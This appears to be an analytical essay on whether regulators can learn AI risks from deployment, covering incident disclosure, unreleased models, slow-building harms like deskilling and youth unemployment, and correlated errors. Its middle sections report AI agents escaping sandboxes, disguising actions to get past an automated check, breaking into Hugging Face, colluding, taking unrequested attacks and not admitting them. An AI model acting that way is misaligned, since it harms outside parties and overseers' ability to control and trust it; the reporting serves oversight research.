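Privacy is the most serious reason for developers to withhold usage data from governments. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and a government with easy access to these conversations could abuse it. British Columbia replies that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to share data with authorities to protect the public. But permission to call the police does not settle when the company should call them. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold aggregate figures. OpenAI could publish how many threats its reviewers escalated last quarter without revealing anything about any user.

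Developers also want to protect their detection methods and trade secrets, and their contracts require them to keep business customers' data confidential. Most of these arguments against publication are much weaker when the recipient is a public body that must keep the information secret. SB 53 reflects this distinction by letting companies redact sensitive material from the documents they publish, while requiring them to explain the redactions and keep the full versions for five years. However, outside researchers cannot check what developers tell the state in confidence, and officials may lack the expertise to do so.

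Incomplete investigations are a fair reason for delay. An early report may name the wrong cause, and the company may need to warn affected organisations first. The EU's rules for high-risk systems deal with this by letting a company send an incomplete first report and finish it later. Incomplete investigations can explain why some of OpenAI's 80 incidents were not yet public in November, but not a refusal to describe them confidentially to the state, if that is what happened.

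Legal exposure is the reason for withholding misuse data that companies are least likely to give in public, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why it matters. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. The figure of 80, now the state's most quoted accusation, also came from OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged break-ins by their systems too, but the state has not sued them over these. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a company that counts its failures carefully and tells investigators the total is providing the main accusation for a lawsuit against itself. Bonta can answer that the suit also concerns what OpenAI withheld, so withholding information did not protect the company either. Companies will still have an incentive to avoid counting as long as the law lets each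 of them decide what is an incident.

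## Capabilities that are unreleased or held behind safeguards

Even a complete record of how people misuse released models would leave out the strongest models. The carry-over premise requires that lessons from one system hold for the next, but public use provides evidence only about systems the public can use. Developers usually run a new model internally before anyone outside the company can use it, and they open some models only to selected partners. They sell others to the general public with safeguards that block the most dangerous uses, so millions of people may have access to a model although hardly any of them see everything it can do.

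The delay before release can by itself leave evidence from public use out of date most of the time. If a developer produces a stronger model every six months and uses each one internally for four months before releasing it, public use provides evidence about its second-best model for four months out of every six.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff a model that could work on one problem by itself for very long periods. It had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one evaluation, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal message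 service, but the contest instructions were to post on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then followed the contest instructions. In another case, an automated check blocked the model from accessing other systems' private solutions. The model disguised what it was doing to get past the check, and told the user it had done this.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. Many of its controls also checked one action at a time, but the failures came from sequences of actions that could each look acceptable. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted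 actions, and the company rated all the remaining ones as low severity. One was an attempt to shut down every program the model had permission to stop, which failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access.

OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The case supports a narrow version of that claim, since real work by a few people exposed faults that tests had missed while the company could still switch the model off. But OpenAI published no counts of the failures, so outsiders cannot tell how common they were or what share the new monitor catches. Outsiders also learned of the failures, the pause and the return to use all at once, on 20 July 2026, several weeks after access had resumed.

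Limiting access to staff did not keep the model's effects inside the company either. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other entrants had already read it, and several later record-breaking entries built on its idea, including one by a model from Anthropic. No harm came of this, but closing the post would not have helped if it had contained something dangerous.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

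On the day OpenAI published that account, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it already sold, and of a research model it never intended to release. It ran both in isolated environments with some safeguards switched off. Agents escaped onto the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the research model drove most of the activity. The company's longer technical report gives the dates.

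| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training runs begin leaving one another messages and reach the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI notices around 26 May |
| 27 June | Monitoring software raises an alert | Responders trace the activity to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service; they repair it and resume the tests | OpenAI tells the maker of the software about a flaw; the leaders of the response do not grasp that agents have been cooperating |
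| 8–13 July | Agents regain internet access and, from 11 July, compromise Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an autonomous AI system | The public knows of the attack, but OpenAI does not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | It asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
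| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and it contacts Hugging Face again | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part | The public and regulators can read the account |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had detected and examined the intrusion largely with its own AI. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to its August report, the alert of 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own network, and nobody then linked it to an attack that Hugging Face had announced three days earlier. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials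 and heard that this had already been done.

Almost eight weeks passed between the first internal sighting and that conversation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response. The team that saw agents exchanging messages in May and the leaders who dealt with the July outage each knew only part of what had happened. A law that requires a company to report what it knows may therefore fail even when nobody is hiding anything.

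At OpenAI's invitation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days in total at the company examining the agents' behaviour on behalf of METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. OpenAI later established that its version of the scoring system did not check for this kind of cheating, so the extra effort, including much of the attack on Hugging Face, did not raise their scores.

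The investigators wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The independent check therefore did not cover the warnings of May and June, when OpenAI might have prevented the attack.

Years of customer records would probably have given no warning of the behaviour. The research model had no customers, and the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol had safeguards that the tested version lacked. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, customers were better protected, but their use of the model could not have shown what it would do without those safeguards. The best early signs were in the training records, where OpenAI later found that rates of complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents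 rose during one training run behind the research model.

OpenAI did apply some lessons internally. In August, it paused internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. On 20 September, an agent running on another internal model escaped during training. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before staff intervened. If that is right, the company had become much faster at detecting problems but still had no automatic way to stop them.

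### Access for selected partners

In spring 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners. A developer learns more from such a release than from internal use, because partners use the model on their own networks and problems. But they are a poor sample of the people regulators worry about. If 50 partners used a model for months without abusing it, the rule of three would put the share of abusers below about 6%, and only among organisations like those partners. That estimate would not apply to criminals, whom the developer deliberately excluded.

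The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that works with developers through voluntary agreements, still learned about Mythos Preview by testing it. It ran the model through simulated attacks in April. In later hacking tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview took prohibited or out-of-scope actions to reach its goal in 7.8% of runs, compared with 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Models often did not admit to these actions when the testers questioned them afterwards.

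The restriction delayed wider access to such abilities only briefly, as OpenAI's widely available GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. A developer that holds back a model can't control its competitors' releases. AISI estimated in 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for part of 2025.

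A regulator that waits for public use therefore has little time to act, and that time is shrinking. It will see a withheld ability in ordinary use only after a rival or an open-weight developer has released it, and if the release is open-weight, no developer will be monitoring the users.

### How safeguards hide capability

When a model goes on general sale, safeguards separate what it can do from what its users get out of it. In rough terms:

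successful misuse per 100 attempts = success rate without safeguards × share of attempts that get past them.

Suppose that, without safeguards, an older model would succeed in 6 of every 100 attempts at some attack. Its safeguards let 40% of attempts through, so about 2.4 in 100 succeed. Its successor would succeed in 30 of every 100 without safeguards, but better safeguards let only 8% through, so again about 2.4 succeed. The success rate in the public record is the same, although the underlying ability has grown fivefold.

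While the safeguards hold, a regulator concerned only with present harm could rely on the flat record. But regulators also have to consider what happens if the safeguards fail, and the two models differ greatly in that respect. Safeguards can fail abruptly. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems. With such a jailbreak, users could within days reach the full abilities of a model that had a clean record of public use.

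Safeguards can also hide useful abilities. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with the leading American models, but their safeguards blocked work on malicious software and incident response, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). It instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI later let Hugging Face join a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access. An observer who saw only ordinary use of the American models would have underestimated both the danger they posed and the help they could offer.

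Developers and government testers switch off some safeguards to get results closer to the model's real ability, but these results are not an upper limit. AISI has found that limiting an agent's computing power lowers its measured ability, so a better-funded attacker might achieve more than the testers did.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether models would attack targets they had not been asked to attack. It ran OpenAI's models in a simulation with their cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, switched off. The testers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's programs rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of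 runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which its predecessors, Sol and GPT-5.5, never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A regulator who had studied only Sol would have had no reason to check how a model interprets an unclear answer.

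Public use of Sol could have given little warning of this, because customers used it with the classifiers on and few would have set it a task in which such an attack was possible. Laboratory tests of Sol would have been more useful, since a rate of 6.3% is enough to show that the hazard exists, but they would still have led to an underestimate of its size. Extrapolating in a straight line from GPT-5.5's zero through Sol's 6.3% gives about 13% for the next model, less than half the rate AISI found. Assuming that Sol's rate would persist would have given less than a quarter of the rate AISI found.

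The rate may differ outside a simulation, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were artificial. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing in the real world. It says OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, but that developers may also need to isolate and monitor the model, and that both precautions could become less reliable as models improve.

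OpenAI's own comparison of the two models gives the opposite impression. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one test, and Astra never did. Socket complained that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the accompanying technical document described them. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office work. These results can all be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. This is a harder problem for a regulator than a simple jump in risk, because even whether risk rose or fell from one model to the next depended on what the testers measured.

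| Test, with safeguards reduced or off where the tester measured hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed a simulated attack nobody had requested | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% of the time | 0% |
| AISI: took over a well-defended simulated company network | No runs | All 11 completed runs |
| Irregular: broke into real software and hardware | Lower success at easy, medium and hard levels | Higher at all three, with most medium and hard challenges still unsolved |

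The third row comes from Zero Energy, a test that AISI spent five months building, with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Eleven successes out of eleven are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, but Sol had no successes at all. The typical cost of a successful run fell from $429 with the first Astra to $168 with the second.

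The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The simulated company had no security staff to respond, and the models' safeguards were off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a set-up error let the models reach protected internal services more easily than AISI had intended. Pass-or-fail scoring on long tasks also makes progress look more sudden than it is, because a model that gets most of the way scores the same as one that gets nowhere. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular used challenges at several levels of difficulty and found a sharp improvement, though most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. AISI had also been reporting for months that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every few months. Repeated tests therefore made the direction of progress predictable,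 although AISI's forecast for its hardest test was wrong.

These results show how a government can learn about an ability that public use does not reveal. OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale two weeks before AISI published its findings, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The company pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the version on sale has stricter safeguards. The British prime minister received the findings before they became public because a government body had tested the model. Two weeks of customers' use would have been very unlikely to reveal them.

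### Whether limited use counts as iterative deployment

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that limited, monitored use is a more careful form of the same practice. A company gives a small group access, monitors its use closely, fixes problems and only then widens access, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2. On this view, the long-running model is a success for the method, and the Hugging Face intrusion is a different kind of case because it happened during a test.

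The first half of the reply is sound, because finding a fault among a few employees is much better than finding it among millions of customers, and the company can still withdraw the model. The second half is less convincing. The tests used unreleased models with fewer protections than the company's products had, and the failure harmed people at another company, Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Van de Poel's condition that a responsible experiment must protect those it exposes applied to these tests too.

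It is also unclear who learns about incidents during internal use. Such use produces no customer complaints or news reports, which are what public incident databases mainly collect. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log them systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. According to Common Dreams, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute argued after the Hugging Face intrusion that governments cannot rely on tests just before commercial release or on companies volunteering information.

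If OpenAI had reported the alert of 27 June at once, a regulator would have had two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. It might not have used them well, since OpenAI's own responders, who knew the system, looked at the same evidence and decided that the test could continue. A regulator's advantage would have been that it could compare companies. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests accidentally connected to the internet. AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in its own hacking tests, which it describes as 122 runs with seven models. Officials who heard about all three early could have seen a common weakness in how the industry tests its strongest models.

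Without such reports, regulators depend on victims to reveal incidents. Between 13 and 19 July, after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI's agents took administrative control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. No outsider had lost anything, so only OpenAI could have reported it.

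## Harms that take years to build up

Unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, a gradual loss of professional skill or a growing reliance on a chatbot for company has no specific date or victim, and years may pass before anyone can measure the effect. The early-signs premise requires that small early effects predict large later ones. When harm builds slowly, as it can with some medicines and chemicals, a regulator sees only a small part of the harm already under way, and that part may not be typical of the rest.

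### What a lag hides

Suppose that use of AI doubles every *d* years and that a harm becomes visible *L* years after the use that caused it. (*L* stands here for the lag, not for the time to entrenchment.) The harm visible today comes from the use of *L* years ago. Use has doubled *L*/*d* times since then, so

share of present use reflected in visible harm = 2^(−*L*/*d*).

If use doubles every year and harms take five years to appear, this year's cases come from a level of use that was 2⁻⁵, or 1/32, of today's. A regulator who counts 1,000 cases this year should expect about 32,000 a year in five years' time, even if use stops growing today. Even after a complete ban, the yearly count would climb to about 32,000 before falling, because the people affected have already been exposed.

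| Lag | Use doubles every 6 months | Use doubles every year | Use doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1/4 | 1/2 | about 7/10 |
| 5 years | 1/1,024 | 1/32 | about 1/6 |
| 10 years | about 1 in a million | 1/1,024 | 1/32 |

The formula overstates the problem once growth slows. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. If that number doubled every year, it would pass the world's population within four years. One lag after use levels off, visible harm reflects the current level of use. The formula also assumes that a year's use does the same harm whichever model people had, although a newer model may be safer or more dangerous than the one that caused today's cases.

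Some harms depend on how much exposure a person has accumulated, and surveys can miss them when most users are new. If the number of users has doubled every year and nobody has quit, half of them started within the past year and only 1/32 have five years' experience. A survey of typical users would mostly describe beginners. People who feel worse may also stop using the product, which leaves healthier users to answer the survey. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so nobody can have used it for five years before November 2027.

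A long lag also leaves room for confounding, in which another cause changes at the same time as the suspected one. If a patient develops a rash the day after taking a new drug, the rash has few other likely explanations. Between 2020 and 2026, schools closed, interest rates rose, office staff began working from home and hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots. Any of these could have affected how lonely people are or how easily they find a first job.

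### Endoscopists working without AI

The measurement of skill loss that medical commentators have discussed most comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) reports a study at four Polish centres that had introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The software was part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors still worked without AI on some days. The researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work on those days with their work before the software arrived.

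Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleagues examined 1,443 unaided colonoscopies by 19 doctors, 795 from the three months before AI was introduced and 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to let the doctors get used to it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience. Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most, and that a fall across several centres and most of the doctors pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". Romańczyk suspects that over-reliance on the software partly caused the fall (Rogelberg, 2025).

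A heavier workload is another plausible explanation for why doctors detected adenomas less often after AI arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre España (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after its introduction, and that busier doctors may have found less. Patients in the later group were also slightly younger. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found the odds of detecting an adenoma 31% lower after AI, but they had no comparison group of centres that became busier without adopting it.

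A regulator could conclude today that skill loss is a plausible hazard and that hospitals can measure it within months, but the study would not justify removing the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points, which is more than the doctors' rate fell when they worked without it. If that gain lasts, patients are still better off while the software is running. They are at risk when it fails or a hospital stops paying for it. Skill loss therefore entrenches the software, because each year of dependence makes it harder to remove.

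Another five years of data would show whether the loss deepens or levels off, and whether more patients develop cancer between examinations. It would also show how well doctors who trained with AI from the start can work without it. Experienced doctors could probably recover the skill by practising regularly without the software, though the study did not test this. Younger doctors would have to learn it for the first time, perhaps from teachers who had lost some of it. Regaining the skill would not reverse cancers that had already developed from missed adenomas.

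Biology accounts for little of the delay so far. The study's last examinations took place in March 2022, and the results appeared in August 2025. The researchers searched the medical literature up to November 2024 and found several guidelines and reviews that warned of skill loss in colonoscopy, but no study that had measured it.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

In the best-known experiment on emotional dependence, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). Some typed, while others talked to a version of ChatGPT with a neutral or more expressive voice. Some discussed personal matters, some impersonal ones and some whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and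 problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control.

At first, the voice versions seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than typing did, but this advantage shrank among the heaviest users. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The trial could not show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used the chatbot more, because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation but let each person decide how much to use the chatbot. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

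A short trial can find no effect even when the long-term harm is large. Suppose that five years of daily use would steadily raise loneliness by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. After four weeks, about 1/65 of that time, the rise would be less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. A trial that compares groups of about 330 people can reliably detect differences of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. To detect the four-week rise, researchers would need more than 250,000 people in each group.

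Early effects could also be misleading. The paper cites earlier work in which short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness, and other work in which some users of the companion app Replika came to feel that the chatbot had needs they had to meet. The same person could go through both stages, and a regulator who saw only the first would count chatbots as a treatment for loneliness.

At present, a regulator could treat heavy daily use as a warning sign that deserves study and ask developers how common it is. The evidence is too weak to set a limit on hours or to tell whether one would help. Developers' own records do not settle the matter either, since Sharma and colleagues found an apparent rise in problematic conversations with Claude but could not explain it.

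Five more years would help only if researchers measure people before they start using chatbots and follow the same people throughout. Meanwhile, comparison will become harder, because fewer people will have never used chatbots, and those who still avoid them will differ from everyone else in other ways. An adult who has drifted away from friends can often find new ones, but someone who spent adolescence confiding mainly in a chatbot might have more social experience to catch up on. No study has yet followed a group using these systems from childhood, because the systems haven't existed long enough.

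### Young workers and the "Canaries" series

There is much more evidence on jobs, and it comes from outside the AI companies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, and divides them into fifths.

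Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89/110 ≈ 0.81), which is the published gap. On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and 16%, but they used a different method, so 13%, 16% and 19% don't form one series.

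Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring, with no rise in the number who leave or lose their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, and is absent where they mostly work on tasks with it. It is also widest in the states that use Claude most for their size. These patterns fit an AI explanation, but *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) calls its results descriptive and says of whether AI is the cause, "we cannot yet answer that question definitively".

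Their own adjustments show why. The following figures compare employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Adjustment | Difference, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not clearly different from zero |

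Adjusting for education halves the estimate. This may be because graduates had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may replace the kind of written, standardised knowledge that a degree teaches, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it showed a gap of about 13 points, while a national census survey showed about 2, with a margin of error that included zero, though the two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial firms.

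Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose remote work as the rival explanation. Beginners working remotely are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so firms prefer people who already know the job. Remote work and AI also affect much the same occupations. Rankings of occupations by exposure to each had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Using 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, Lambert and Schindler found that either exposure alone predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors by 2025. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

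The timing partly supports the view that remote work, rather than AI, reduced junior hiring. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Federal Reserve researchers estimated that remote work could account for up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, returned to their earlier level by November 2022, and then fell about 17 points below it. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to payroll data, exposure to AI still predicted a decline. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler rely on online professional profiles and advertisements.

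Canadian figures fit the AI explanation less well. Statistics Canada found that between 2022 and 2026, the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily replace, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The Bank of Canada found that people in highly exposed occupations face a growing risk of unemployment because new jobs are harder to find, but it says the rise began in 2019.

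A labour ministry could conclude today that young Americans are getting fewer first jobs in some office occupations, and that AI may be responsible for anywhere from very little to most of the decline. The choice of remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is remote work, employers can redesign training and mentoring. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* calls this "a much more manageable problem" than AI replacing workers. Help for young people seeking a first job would be useful either way, so a ministry could offer it before economists agree on the cause.

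Five more years of data should make it easier to separate the two causes, provided remote work stays roughly where it is while firms use AI more. If the gap kept widening under those conditions, it would be hard to blame on remote work. But a worker who was 23 in 2023 will be 31 by then. Lambert and Schindler cite earlier research that found lasting career damage among people who started work in bad years. Firms could quickly resume hiring beginners, but they would still lack the experienced staff those missing beginners would have become.

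### Early measures in place of late outcomes

Defenders of learning from use have a good reply to the problem of lag. Researchers don't have to wait for the final harm, because they can watch an early proxy, a quantity that changes soon and predicts the late outcome. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* applies this idea to jobs by updating the payroll figures every month, on the theory that the most affected groups "can provide a leading indicator" for the wider economy. The gain could be large. If use doubles every year, a proxy that responds after one year reflects half of present use, while an outcome that responds after five years reflects only 1/32.

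A proxy is useful only if it predicts the outcome, and the adenoma detection rate is the strongest candidate among the three cases. Large observational studies have linked higher rates to fewer later cancers. But Budzyń and colleagues also counted advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become dangerous, and doctors found 0.062 per examination before AI and 0.063 after. If the doctors were overlooking mainly small growths, the number of cancers might hardly change. However, advanced adenomas are rare, and the margin of error is wide enough that the rate could have fallen by nearly half. Two reasonable proxies from the same patients therefore support different conclusions, and researchers can determine which is better only from later cancer records.

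Loneliness after four weeks is a much weaker proxy. Nobody has shown that it predicts loneliness after five years of use, and the earlier findings of short-term benefit suggest that the long-term effect could be the opposite of the short-term one.

Young workers' employment probably predicts their own later careers, judging by studies that followed people who entered weak job markets in the past. It may be a poor proxy for job losses among everyone else, though this is still unknown. After three and a half years, experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI still show no comparable gap. Wider losses may be yet to come, or AI may replace beginners while making senior workers more valuable, as the payroll data for older workers partly suggest.

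Testing whether a proxy predicts a later harm takes as long as the harm takes to appear, because researchers have to follow the same people until then. If the harm takes five years to appear and a new model comes out every six months, researchers would finish checking the proxy for the first model when its tenth successor came out. Regulators can shorten the wait by using proxies that doctors or economists have already tested for other causes, though AI may act differently from those causes. An untested proxy can still justify closer monitoring or a measure that is easy to undo.

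Even a good proxy needs a baseline for comparison. Budzyń and colleagues could measure a decline only because the centres had kept records of unaided examinations from before they introduced the software. A hospital that starts using AI in every room without such records cannot find out later how well its doctors performed before.

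## Harms that appear only when AI is widely adopted

Some harms depend on how many organisations use the same kind of AI system, so a hospital, bank or employer that tries it alone may correctly report that nothing went wrong. Even a hospital with perfect records can measure only the effects on its own doctors and patients. These harms weaken the premise that early releases give warning of later problems, because their early effects may be too rare to notice, or absent until use passes a certain level.

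### When a harm needs two users

Suppose companies let AI agents negotiate contracts, and two agents bargaining with each other sometimes agree to terms neither company would have accepted. If a share *a* of companies uses such agents and companies deal with one another at random, both sides use agents in *a*² of all negotiations. At 2% adoption, that is 0.04% of negotiations, or one in 2,500. At 50% adoption, it is 25%, so a 25-fold increase in users causes a 625-fold increase in harm.

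In a region with 100,000 negotiations a year, AI agents would negotiate with each other in 40 of them at 2% adoption. If one in 100 of these goes wrong, there would be an average of 0.4 failures a year, and about two years in three would pass without any. At 50% adoption, the average would be 250 failures a year, but a regulator who scaled up the early rate in proportion to the number of users would have predicted ten.

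In July 2026, 22% of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. If all of them used negotiating agents, about 4.8% of negotiations would have an agent on each side, roughly a fifth of the 25% expected at 50% adoption. But the Census figure counts a bakery that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a bank that lets AI move money, and what an agent is allowed to do matters more than whether a firm has one.

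British financial firms answered that question in an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial markets. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the results, and the last column below adds the square.

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms | Chance that two firms picked at random both have such agents |
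|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% | 64% |
| Act within set restrictions | 46% | 21% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | 4.8% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% | 0.04% |

Finance may therefore have plenty of experience with AI assistants and almost none with two highly autonomous agents dealing with each other. However, early adopters often trade among themselves rather than with firms at random, so problems could appear sooner in their part of the economy than one would expect from the national average.

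### The same mistake at many institutions

An employer who rejects a good applicant by mistake does limited damage if other employers judge differently. Applicants may lose that protection if employers use AI models that make the same mistakes, even when the models come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In a separate set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

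More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Firms that each switch to the best available model will therefore tend to become more alike in their errors without meaning to.

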